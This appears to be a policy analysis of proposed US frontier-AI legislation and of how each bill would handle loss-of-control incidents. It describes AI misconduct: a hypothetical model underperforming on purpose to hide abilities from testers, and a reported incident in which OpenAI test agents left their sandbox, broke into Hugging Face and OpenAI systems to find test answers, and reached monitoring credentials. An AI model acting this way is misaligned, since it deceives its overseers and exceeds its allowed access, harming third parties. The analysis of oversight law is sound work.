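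The main problem with these arguments is that they support limiting the office's veto better than they support limiting its testing. If scientists don't know how to measure whether a model will obey its developer, the government has reason to collect more such measurements but not to ban models based on them. Congress could have let the office require developers to run experimental tests for deception or resistance to shutdown and report the results, while allowing it to block a release only over the five listed risks. Officials would then have learned which tests worked, and developers would still have known in advance what could get a model rejected.

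The narrow scope would also have become harder to defend as the science improved. If someone had invented an excellent test for scheming in 2025, the Under Secretary could have required it only as part of a test for one of the five listed risks. The secretary's regular recommendations to Congress would not have removed this limit, because they concerned which models the bill covered and had to be based on the same risks.

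A broader veto would still have come too late to stop a loss of control before release, and the rules that applied during training covered only the five risks and theft. To deal with loss of control properly, the senators would have had to regulate how companies use their own models, which they did not attempt in either their framework or their bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

The idea of a Commerce office returned on 23 July 2026, when Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more Republican sponsors, Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin, and two more Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a title very close to the one in the Romney bill but with a quite different job. The new Under Secretary would write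 rules for developers, receive their incident reports, and license the organisations that audit them, but would not review models before release.

The threshold for a frontier model is again 10^26 operations, now including any later fine-tuning. The text on Trahan's website misprints this as "10✖26", but the sponsors' summary makes the intended number clear. All developers of such models would have to publish a report on each model when they release it and tell the Under Secretary about any "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred.

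Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control is a critical safety incident even if it causes no harm, and so is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Both could happen entirely inside a company. The Romney bill would have given the government no right to be told about either unless the incident also involved CBRN or cyber risks.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't define loss of control, however. It lists the theft of model weights as a separate incident, so a company would have a weak argument that loss of control means losing possession of a model. It is less clear how serious a loss of control has to be. An engineer who needs three attempts to stop an agent has lost control of it for a minute or two. If companies reported every such case, officials could miss the important ones, but companies might instead decide for themselves that most don't count. The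 Under Secretary could set out what a report must contain, but a statutory definition would have helped.

The bill qualifies deception more carefully, requiring a report only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. The exception for evaluations is sensible, since researchers deliberately tempt models to deceive them, and a duty to report every success would discourage the research. But these experiments can give the earliest warning that a model is inclined to deceive people. A large developer might have to mention the results anyway, because the bill would require it to send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

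The bill would place more duties on companies with higher revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. A "very large" developer has had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It would also need a licensed organisation to judge continually whether its precautions were adequate, including those for models that only its own staff used.

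The revenue requirement leaves a gap. A company might raise $5 billion from investors and spend it all on developing superintelligence, selling nothing until it succeeded. With no revenue, it would need neither a plan nor an auditor. It would have to report incidents, but the government would mostly depend on the company to notice them. The company would keep its most capable models in-house for years, where a loss of control could go unnoticed. A threshold based on spending alone would cover such a company.

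The commerce secretary would have one power over every frontier developer, the power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a quick hearing if the developer demanded one, and the developer could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, ten times the maximum under the Romney bill.

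This power is better than the Romney office's veto for dealing with loss of control, because the secretary could act against a model that no outsider had ever used. It may be worse for dealing with misuse, because the risk has to be present or impending. If a new model made it somewhat easier to produce a pathogen but nobody was known to be planning an attack, the secretary might struggle to show that the risk was imminent. The Romney office could have blocked that model's release without evidence of a planned attack.

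Emergency orders would also be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would give developers some protection from improvised government action of the kind that took two models offline in June 2026. But the public would depend on the commerce secretary alone to act in an emergency. The secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary, who could not issue or veto an order.

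### Criticism and revision

Supporters of stronger regulation mostly saw the FRONTIER Act as an improvement on the June draft of the Great American AI Act. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, called it the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement on Capitol Releases. Purser liked the FRONTIER Act's auditing rules and that it would override fewer state laws than the June draft.

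Others doubted that the new office could do its job. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, predicted an "unprepared, underpowered office". The June draft would have given the testing centre $100 million a year. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no section authorising money for the Under Secretary, though large developers would pay fees to cover the cost of registering them. The Romney bill, despite its gaps, specified a budget, 50 special hires and the kinds of expertise the office needed. It also required the Senate to confirm its Under Secretary, while the commerce secretary alone would choose the one in the FRONTIER Act.

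The same post pointed out that the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but never lower it. This is hard to reconcile with another clause, which requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it includes all models that present catastrophic risk. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, the Under Secretary would be required to include them but unable to do so. The Romney bill would at least have required the commerce secretary to consider recommending a lower threshold to Congress.

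ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the act would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. The second objection is slightly too strong. Another LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, noted that members of the public could report critical safety incidents confidentially, and that would include employees. But the Under Secretary would have to review only the reports that came from developers, and could ignore the rest. The act also omits the June draft's protections for whistleblowers, so a company could still fire an employee who made a report. These are serious gaps in a system for detecting loss of control, because the first person to find out will often be an engineer whose employer would prefer not to disclose it.

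After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, pushed to add rules on keeping AI systems contained and to hold a markup in September, Kelley (2026) reported in August in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Containment rules might prevent a loss of control, while a duty to report one within 72 hours helps officials respond. A successful markup would not have guaranteed a vote. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

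On 19 November 2026, Trahan summarized an updated FRONTIER Act in a press release carried by Targeted News Service and promised the full text later. The summary could not settle several of the act's problems, such as what counts as loss of control and whether a developer without revenue needs an auditor, because these depend on exact wording.

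## September 2025: The Hawley–Blumenthal bill for testing at the Department of Energy

On 29 September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers of the largest AI models take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Of the four proposals, only this one defines loss of control and requires an agency to test for it. It is also much milder than the licensing plan the two senators published in 2023. According to the U.S. Senate text, the bill's purpose is to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for regulating AI, so the programme is best understood as compulsory research.

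### Seven kinds of loss of control

The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. For each one, the department would collect data on the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident". That term includes loss of control, scheming, weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, and attempts at any of these.

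A loss-of-control scenario, in the bill's definition, is one in which an AI system does any of the following:

- acts contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without permission
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
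- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is "harmful to humanity".

Only the last of these requires any harm, and none requires that people have trouble correcting or stopping the system. Read literally, the bill therefore counts some minor, easily fixed errors as loss-of-control scenarios. Suppose an office manager asks an AI assistant to book a call for 3 p.m. London time, but the assistant books it for 3 p.m. New York time because a programmer made a mistake with time zones. The assistant has followed its programming but acted contrary to its instructions, and under the bill, deviating from either is enough. A lawyer might dispute whether the manager is an "operator", a word the bill doesn't define.

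Such a broad definition would be unworkable in a law that banned models after a loss of control, because every AI system sometimes does something nobody asked for. The breadth matters much less in S. 2938, because a developer faces no penalty for having a model that meets the definition. The definition determines what the testers collect data about, and breadth has some advantages for that purpose. Researchers would want to know whether small departures from instructions become more serious as models improve, and a developer couldn't withhold records by arguing that an episode was too minor to count.

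The breadth could still produce useless statistics. Suppose a model ignores an instruction once in every 1,000 tasks, and that each task is independent of the others. The chance that it does so at least once in 10,000 tasks is:

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

By that measure, a loss-of-control scenario would be practically certain for any widely used model, and Congress would learn nothing about whether the model might resist being shut down. The bill allows the department to avoid this by reporting the seven kinds of behaviour separately and grading them by severity, but doesn't require it. The definition would cause more trouble if Congress later copied it into a licensing law, and the bill asks the department to recommend licensing requirements.

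The definition of loss of control also covers some cases of misuse. When a user jailbreaks a chatbot, tricking it into ignoring its safety rules, the chatbot deviates from rules its designers set. A terrorist who gets a recipe for nerve gas this way is misusing the model, but the bill would also count the episode as loss of control.

This overlap may be useful, because the bill's treatment of misuse is oddly narrow, covering weaponisation by foreign adversaries, foreign terrorist organisations and other adversaries of the US government. An American who wants to poison a crowd for private reasons may not belong to any of these groups. The bill never mentions chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which made up most of the Romney bill's list of risks. The Department of Energy could test for these risks under the heading of weaponisation, and probably would, given its nuclear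 expertise.

### Scheming and superintelligence

The bill defines scheming as behaviour by an AI system "to deceive human designers or operators". Its two examples are hiding the system's true capabilities and objectives, and attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms.

The definition of scheming is narrower than the one for loss of control because deception has to be the aim. A model is scheming if it can answer a chemistry question but gives a wrong answer so that testers will underrate it, but not if it invents a court case because it is bad at law. A tester who sees only a wrong answer can't tell whether the model is scheming or made a mistake. The tester could, for example, ask the same questions again after leading the model to expect that a high score will get it retrained, and see whether its score drops. The bill lets the department choose the method.

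The bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that has, or could easily be modified to have, three characteristics. It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and it is potentially able to modify or enhance itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control".

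The 2025 definition requires a system to meet all three tests, while the ban that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a year later would apply to a system that met either of two. But words such as "most", "potentially" and "plausibly" make the 2025 definition much less strict than this suggests, and it might cover a system well short of what most people mean by "superintelligence". As with loss of control, the definition has little effect, because it only determines what the department has to study and advise Congress about. A developer could legally build a system that met it.

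### What developers would have to do

A covered developer would have to take part in the programme and, on request, give the energy secretary whatever was needed to carry it out. That could include the system's code, training data and weights, and details of how the developer trained it. Nobody could release a covered system without meeting both requirements.

The fine for breaking either duty or the ban would be at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum daily fine in the Romney bill. A company that refused to take part for a year would owe at least $365 million, or about 7% of revenue for a company taking in $5 billion a year. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged this high enough to hurt even the largest companies. That seems right for most of them, but a company that thought it was months away from superintelligence might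 pay. A court might then have to impose a larger fine, which it could do because the bill sets no upper limit.

The bill doesn't specify who would set the fine, how long a company would have to answer a request, or how it could contest the request. A developer that thought the department had no good reason to demand its weights would have to hand them over or risk the fine while it went to court.

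The duties would also apply to more than the big laboratories, because the bill defines a covered developer as anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a covered system. A ten-person start-up that retrained a very large open model would have to take part, even if it had never seen the original training data. The secretary would presumably ask such a firm only for what it had.

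### No pass mark

Some news coverage described the bill as a government approval system. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that developers could not release a model until it met "required safety criteria" and would be fined for operating without "government clearance". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) described "testing and approval before deployment".

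The bill contains no safety criteria. To release a model, a developer only has to take part in the programme and supply what the department asks for. A company could put a model on sale the day after learning that it had deceived testers and shown them how to shut down a power grid. But a company that refused to supply its training data could not release its model, even if the model was safe. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), the first report on the bill, correctly described the requirement as a duty to submit information and comply with the programme before deployment.

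Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", Reason reported. The bill gives no official a veto, but Ball may have been partly right about how it would work, because the bill doesn't define taking part in the programme. A hostile energy secretary could decide that a developer hadn't taken part until the tests were finished, then spend a year on them or keep asking for more data. A court could reject requests that weren't "necessary" to the programme, but the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test. The Romney bill, which did give an official a veto, limited each review to 90 days.

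Coyle (2025), in *Review*, called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become an active one, and pointed out that nothing in it forbids the Department of Energy from regulating. The last point is weak, because a federal agency can regulate only with authority from Congress. The only rule the bill expressly lets the secretary propose is a new definition of the systems it covers. Even that could not take effect until Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which requires passage by both chambers and normally the president's signature.

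### Training runs and internal use

The ban applies only when a developer gives outsiders access to a model, but the duty to take part can begin much earlier, because the definition of a covered developer includes a person "taking steps to initiate a training run". Suppose a company starts training a model in January, finishes in June, uses it internally for six months and then puts it on sale. The department could ask for the training data in January and the weights in June. If the company refused, it would owe fines from then on, even though it had released nothing. But the department could not stop the training or the internal use, whatever it found.

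MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill but objects that it creates no disclosure requirements before training or internal use. This is slightly overstated, since the department could request information at either stage. The objection is still a good one in practice, because developers would have to answer requests but would not have to announce a training run, so the department might not know whom to ask. A company could train a model and use it for months before anyone in government heard of it. Adding one sentence to the bill requiring notice of large training runs would fix this.

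A company might also argue that a model it built only for its own research isn't "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". The bill takes its definition of that phrase from federal gun law. Courts have usually read such phrases broadly, so the argument would probably fail, but it could delay a request.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, urged a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 to go further and require evaluations during development and internal use. He also wanted developers to preserve the "chain of thought", the written reasoning that an AI agent produces as it works, so that people could trace what it had done and why. Under S. 2938 the department could test a model still in development and ask for records of its reasoning, but it would not have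 to do either. Developers would not have to keep the records.

### Classified tests and advice on nationalisation

The department would run standardised, classified tests. The bill requires red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and methods at least as good as the jailbreaks people are likely to use. Where feasible, independent assessors would also run classified tests. The department would also arrange "blind model evaluations", which presumably means the evaluators wouldn't know whose model they were testing.

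Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks the testers had found. The department would also recommend containment measures and contingency plans. It might, for example, advise a company to run a certain model only on computers without internet access, but the company could ignore the advice.

In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), a press release from Hawley's office, Blumenthal promised that the programme would give the public the information it needed to benefit from AI while avoiding many of its pitfalls. But the bill doesn't require the department to publish anything. Developers would get the reports, Congress the recommendations, and the public whatever officials decided to declassify.

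The bill also doesn't require developers to report incidents, which is surprising given how carefully it defines them. The energy secretary could ask a company for its records of an incident, but only after learning of or suspecting one. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted in Biometric Update, has argued that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough", and that Congress should combine it with adverse-event reporting. The FRONTIER Act of 2026 is better in this respect because it would require developers to report a loss of control.

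The clause that attracted the most attention would require the department to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise". These options include "potential nationalization", under which the government would take ownership of AI companies or their systems. The department could only propose nationalisation, and the bill gives nobody the power to carry it out. An article in Reason wrongly claimed that the department "would be allowed to nationalize the technology" if it thought adverse events were probable enough.

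The department's most important document would be a plan for permanent federal oversight, due within 360 days. In it, the department would have to analyse the test results, including any signs that models can replicate themselves or automate AI research. It would also have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically, and suggest any changes needed in government, such as a new office or agency. Hawley and Blumenthal had left most of these questions open in 2023 and now wanted the department to answer them with evidence.

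### If the bill had become law on the day it was introduced

Had the bill become law on 29 September 2025, its calendar would have looked like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Developers' duties, the ban and the fines take effect |
| 28 December 2025 | Deadline for the department to establish the programme (90 days) |
| 24 September 2026 | Plan for permanent oversight due (360 days) |
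| 24 September 2027, then at least yearly | Updated plan due |
| 29 September 2032 | Programme ends unless Congress renews it (7 years) |

The developers' duties would have begun before the programme because the bill doesn't delay them. For up to 90 days, companies would have had to take part in a programme that didn't exist. Read literally, the bill would have stopped anyone from releasing a covered model for most of the last quarter of 2025, though a court would more likely have excused the companies. The same problem would return in 2032, because the seven-year limit applies to the programme but not to the duties or the ban.

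The department would have had at most 270 days between its deadline for establishing the programme and the plan's due date. In that time it would have needed to hire testers, get them security clearances, obtain models from several companies and test them. The first plan would probably have relied heavily on government scientists' existing work, and the yearly updates might have been more valuable. Still, the first plan would have reached Congress in the same month that senators were arguing about AI agents hacking into outside systems, and would have given them at least some government data on how likely such behaviour was.

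### Marsha Blackburn's larger bill

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became a cosponsor of S. 2938 in March 2026. She sat on the Commerce Committee, which had the bill, and chaired one of its subcommittees. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggests that her influence might be enough to get the bill considered, although the AI industry's opposition might still stop it. No member of the House appears to have introduced a companion bill.

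That same week Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, that included the whole testing programme. The draft also combined proposals from both parties on children's safety, copyright, online speech and other subjects. Her office had already listed the testing programme in a December 2025 summary of the plan. The draft kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and compulsory participation, according to Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act bill sets direction for future US AI regulation* (2026).

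The draft would also have written CAISI, the Commerce Department's voluntary testing centre, into law. A developer could therefore have received a request for voluntary testing from one federal body and a demand for its model's weights from another.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's version may have fixed the problem of duties that begin before the programme exists. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* states that the act would take effect 180 days after enactment, except where it provided otherwise. The department would still have had to establish the programme within 90 days, so the programme would have been running before anyone had to take part.

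Blackburn told a hearing that President Trump had asked her to "take a shot at drafting" a framework for AI, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). The draft was named after Trump and provided for a study of nationalising AI companies, although he opposed most regulation of them. The White House did not directly comment on the draft, which Blackburn had not yet introduced.

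Adding a small bill to a large package can win it support from people who care about other parts of the package, but it can also bring opposition. Blackburn's draft would have ended websites' protection under Section 230 and declared that training AI on copyrighted works without permission is not fair use, so a technology company with no objection to government testing would still have had reasons to oppose it.

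### Secrecy, money and delay

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as a serious attempt at transparency and accountability, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. In its article, MIRI was more enthusiastic, praising the bill for taking superintelligence seriously enough to consider nationalisation and for setting a precedent that the government can impose burdens, even small ones, on AI development. It suggested one large addition, which would require the plan for permanent oversight to explain how to prevent or manage superintelligence in other countries, most likely through international agreements. This would be sensible because even an excellent programme could provide no information about a system in a Chinese laboratory.

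The precedent that pleased MIRI's author is roughly what worried Coyle and Ball. Both sides expected the programme to lead to something stronger.

The sharpest criticism came in April 2026 in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster*, which was about Blackburn's draft but applies almost equally to S. 2938. The foundation's main concern was theft of model weights, which can represent billions of dollars of research in a file small enough for a thumb drive. Each further copy gives foreign spies another target. The foundation cited past breaches as reasons to doubt that the Department of Energy could protect the weights. Hackers broke into the department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014, and Russian intelligence got into its business networks in 2020. In July 2025, foreign hackers breached a plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons.

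Supporters could reply that the secretary would not have to copy anyone's weights. The bill lets the department ask for them if they are necessary, and many tests would only require using the model on the company's own computers. Tests that did need the weights could take place on classified systems, which are better protected than business networks. These answers are reasonable, but they depend on the department being careful, because the bill sets no security standard for the weights the department collects. A better version would require testers to leave the weights with the developer whenever possible.

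Coyle added that the bill wouldn't stop the department from sharing what it learned, or protect the information from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records. That act already exempts trade secrets and properly classified information, which limits the risk of public disclosure. The lack of limits on sharing is partly a strength, because under S. 2938 the department could warn another agency about a dangerous model. The institute bills would keep regulators from using much of what the testers learned.

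A more serious problem is that the bill authorises no money, and red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers would be expensive. The department might borrow staff and computers from its laboratories' other projects. It could also recommend more funding in its plan, but by then nearly a year would have passed.

The foundation also thought the programme would duplicate CAISI, which already had relationships with developers and the national laboratories. It believed CAISI's creation had settled the debate over compulsory testing in favour of voluntary cooperation, and that Congress should strengthen that arrangement instead of building an "FDA for AI models". The point about duplication is fair, and Congress could address it by giving CAISI's staff a role in the tests. But a commerce secretary created CAISI by renaming an existing institute, which could hardly settle a question for Congress.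 The comparison with the Food and Drug Administration doesn't fit very well either, since the FDA can reject a drug based on its test results.

Reason objected that developers would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products instead of keeping America's lead in AI. How much time and money they lost would depend mostly on how quickly the department worked. A test that began during training might not delay a release, but one that began a week before the release could delay it for months. A deadline would have answered much of this objection. Without one, developers would have to trust the department to work quickly, and a company's competitors might gain from any delay. The nationalisation clause could also make investors nervous, even though it calls only for a list of options.

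In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" safety standards set by the government as a minimum. S. 2938 alone would not meet that minimum, because it only asks the department to recommend standards. The letter also called for independent examination of models before companies use them internally. Americans for Responsible Innovation had praised the bill a year earlier, but after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, the group no longer seemed to think testing without standards was enough.

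### The 2026 push for a vote

Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). In September 2026 he told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally. He was glad of that but wanted to "firm it up" so that it would continue. Supporters of the AI Safety Institute had made the same argument for codifying it, but Hawley also wanted to make participation compulsory.

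That month Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. They argued that swarms of rogue AI agents had hacked public websites and systems, and that this had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to the country's computer infrastructure. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The week before, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had said publicly that they feared their companies' products threatened human existence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed the Hawley–Blumenthal bill among three AI bills that had no timetable for a vote.

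On 30 September, Hawley chaired a Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents, where Blumenthal again urged support for the testing programme. The subcommittee could publicise the testing bill but not mark it up, because it was still with the Commerce Committee. Roll Call reported that Hawley concentrated on a new bill he was about to introduce. The new bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and make clear that criminal hacking laws apply to both.

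The two bills could strengthen each other. S. 2938 would let a company release a model despite terrible test results, but a federal report would then be on file showing that the company knew about the danger. If the model later shut down a hospital, that report would be strong evidence of recklessness, though the hospital's lawyers might have trouble getting it because the tests would be classified.

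## How each proposal would have handled a loss-of-control incident

Two cases show how each of the four proposals would have worked if Congress had enacted it as written and the responsible agency had been fully operating by the summer of 2026. In the first, which is hypothetical, a developer finds before release that its model hides abilities from testers. In the second, which happened in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

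### A model that hides its abilities

A company has trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations and plans to start selling access to it in September. In June, its testers give the model hard technical questions, and it gets 40% of them right. They then put the same questions into what looks like ordinary office work, and it gets 80% right. After ruling out other explanations, they conclude that the model recognises tests and does badly on purpose. Nobody outside the company has used the model, and it has caused no harm.

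Hiding an ability on a safety test is scheming, but the company hasn't lost control, since it has caught the model and can retrain or shelve it. The discovery casts doubt on every other safety test the model has taken. The hidden ability is relevant to the five risks in the Romney bill if the test questions were about nerve agents, but not if they were about speeding up AI research.

### The Hugging Face break-in

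In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to its first public account (OpenAI, 2026), it ran the tests in an isolated environment, with some of its usual safeguards off to see the models' full abilities. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a more restricted form, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model caused most of the damage.

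The models went looking for the answers to the test problems instead of just solving them. They got onto the internet and guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, might have the solutions. They then broke into Hugging Face to get them.

The agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to the technical report OpenAI published later. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI agent system that had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know whose model was behind it.

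OpenAI didn't know either. On 19 July its monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its own network. The next day, staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had taken, and linked the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). In May an internal team had seen agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

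OpenAI began shutting the tests down soon after the alarm on 19 July, so this incident was less serious than one in which a developer can't turn off its model. But for a week after the break-in, the company didn't know that its own agents were responsible, so being able to shut them down didn't help much during that time.

### Five questions about each case

In the table, (T) marks an answer that the proposal's text settles, and (R) marks an interpretation that a court or regulator might reject. The 2023 licensing plan was only a one-page framework, so even its (T) answers could have changed in drafting. The table assumes that OpenAI trained both of its models with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but its July statement gives no training compute figure for either.

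| Case and proposal | Is the developer covered? | Does the event trigger a duty? | Who learns of it, and when? | Can the agency stop the model? | What is the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden abilities:** licensing framework | Yes (T) | Perhaps a report, if this is an "adverse incident" (R) | The oversight body, if the company reports it; users at release (R) | Perhaps, if the model needs a new licence (R) | None stated (T) |
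| **Hidden abilities:** Romney bill | Yes (R) | No incident report, but an evaluation before release (T) | The Commerce office, probably just before release (R) | It can block release, but only over CBRN or cyber risks (T) | None for the deception; up to $1 million a day for skipping the evaluation (T) |
| **Hidden abilities:** institute bills | No (T) | No (T) | The institute, if the company volunteers it (T) | No (T) | None (T) |
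| **Hidden abilities:** Energy bill | Yes (T) | Only to take part and answer requests (T) | The Energy Department, if it asks or its tests reveal it (T) | No (T) | None for the deception; at least $1 million a day for not cooperating (T) |
| **Hugging Face:** licensing framework | Yes (T) | Probably a report (R) | The oversight body, once OpenAI makes the connection on 20 July (R) | No such power stated (T) | Enforcement or a lawsuit; no amounts stated (R) |
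| **Hugging Face:** Romney bill | Yes for GPT-5.6 Sol; doubtful for the research model (R) | No incident report (T) | The office, probably from the news on 21 July (R) | No (R) | Perhaps up to $1 million a day for breaking safety or security standards (R) |
| **Hugging Face:** institute bills | No (T) | No (T) | The institute, whenever OpenAI chooses (T) | No (T) | None (T) |
| **Hugging Face:** Energy bill | Yes for OpenAI; arguable for the research model alone (R) | Only to take part and answer requests (T) | The Energy Department, probably by asking after 21 July (R) | No (T) | None for the break-in; at least $1 million a day for not cooperating (T) |

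### Does an unreleased model count?

The licensing framework applies to companies "developing" sophisticated models, so it covers a company whether or not it has released its model. The Energy bill almost as clearly covers the invented company, which is building a model to sell. Whether the bill covers the research model is less clear, because OpenAI could argue that it wasn't built "for use in interstate or foreign commerce".

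That argument probably wouldn't help OpenAI much. GPT-5.6 Sol would already make it a covered developer, and a covered developer has to supply whatever information the programme needs. The bill defines an "advanced" system by training compute alone, so the department could also reasonably ask for records of the research model. A company with no product on the market would have a better chance of refusing.

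The Romney bill covers only models that are "accessible to users in the United States". A court would probably apply that to the invented company's model, which will soon be on sale, but would be less likely to apply it to a research model that nobody plans to release. To cover the research model, the government would have to argue that the few OpenAI employees who worked with it were "users". That reading is possible, and the condition may have been meant mainly to exclude foreign models that Americans can't use.

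Winning the argument wouldn't achieve much, though, because the bill requires a person "seeking to deploy" a model to evaluate it and notify the office, and OpenAI wasn't seeking to deploy its research model. OpenAI would only have to follow the office's red-teaming standards and the government's cybersecurity standards.

The agents' escape would not have counted as deployment under either Senate bill. Both define deployment as "an action taken by" the developer to give outsiders access. OpenAI took no such action, and nobody at Hugging Face got to use the models. A model can therefore escape its developer's control and break into another company without triggering either bill's rules on deployment.

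### Is an autonomous break-in a "cyber risk"?

The Romney bill does not define "cyber risk". In ordinary English, the term clearly covers software breaking into a company's servers, but a developer could plausibly argue that the bill is only about people misusing models. Its findings refer to "bad actors", and its baseline is what "a person" could do without a frontier model. On that reading, the July 2026 incident would fall outside the bill because no person was trying to attack Hugging Face.

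The broader reading is better. The office's first purpose is to oversee risks "posed by" frontier models, whoever or whatever causes them. The definition of red-teaming also lists undesirable behaviour by a system separately from misuse and applies both to cyber risks, which there would have been little reason to do if cyber risks came only from misuse.

On that reading, the office could have acted before the break-in by setting standards for reducing cyber risks while a company develops and trains a model. Testing is arguably part of development, so the office might, for example, have required developers to run hacking tests only on computers with no route to the internet. If the research model was covered and OpenAI had broken such a standard from 8 to 20 July, the fine could have reached $12 million.

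The office still couldn't have stopped either model. It can review a model only after a developer gives notice of a planned release, and OpenAI would not have sent notice for the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. If the office had cleared it earlier, the bill would not have let the office reopen the review after the incident.

The office's best opportunity would have come with OpenAI's next release. Sabin reported in August that OpenAI was delaying a model called Astra while it reconsidered its safety practices. When OpenAI gave notice that it planned to release Astra, the Under Secretary could have demanded the company's records of the break-in and blocked the release if the model posed a serious enough cyber risk to national security. A good hacking test would probably have been relevant even under the narrower reading, since a model that can break into a company unaided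 can also help a criminal do it.

In the hidden-abilities case, the office could block the release over hidden knowledge of nerve agents but not over a hidden ability to do AI research. The bill also requires the company to submit only the results of the official evaluation, not everything its testers have found, so a company could report the 40% score and leave out the 80% one. This would be risky because other federal law punishes people who knowingly mislead an agency, but a duty to disclose known signs of deception would be much better.

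### Does testing at Energy lead to an order to stop?

The Energy bill covers both cases more clearly than the others do. OpenAI's agents exceeded the scope their operators intended, which is enough to qualify as a loss-of-control scenario. The bill also includes attempts, so earlier warnings such as the agents' failed efforts to get online in May would have been "adverse AI incidents" even if no agent had ever reached Hugging Face.

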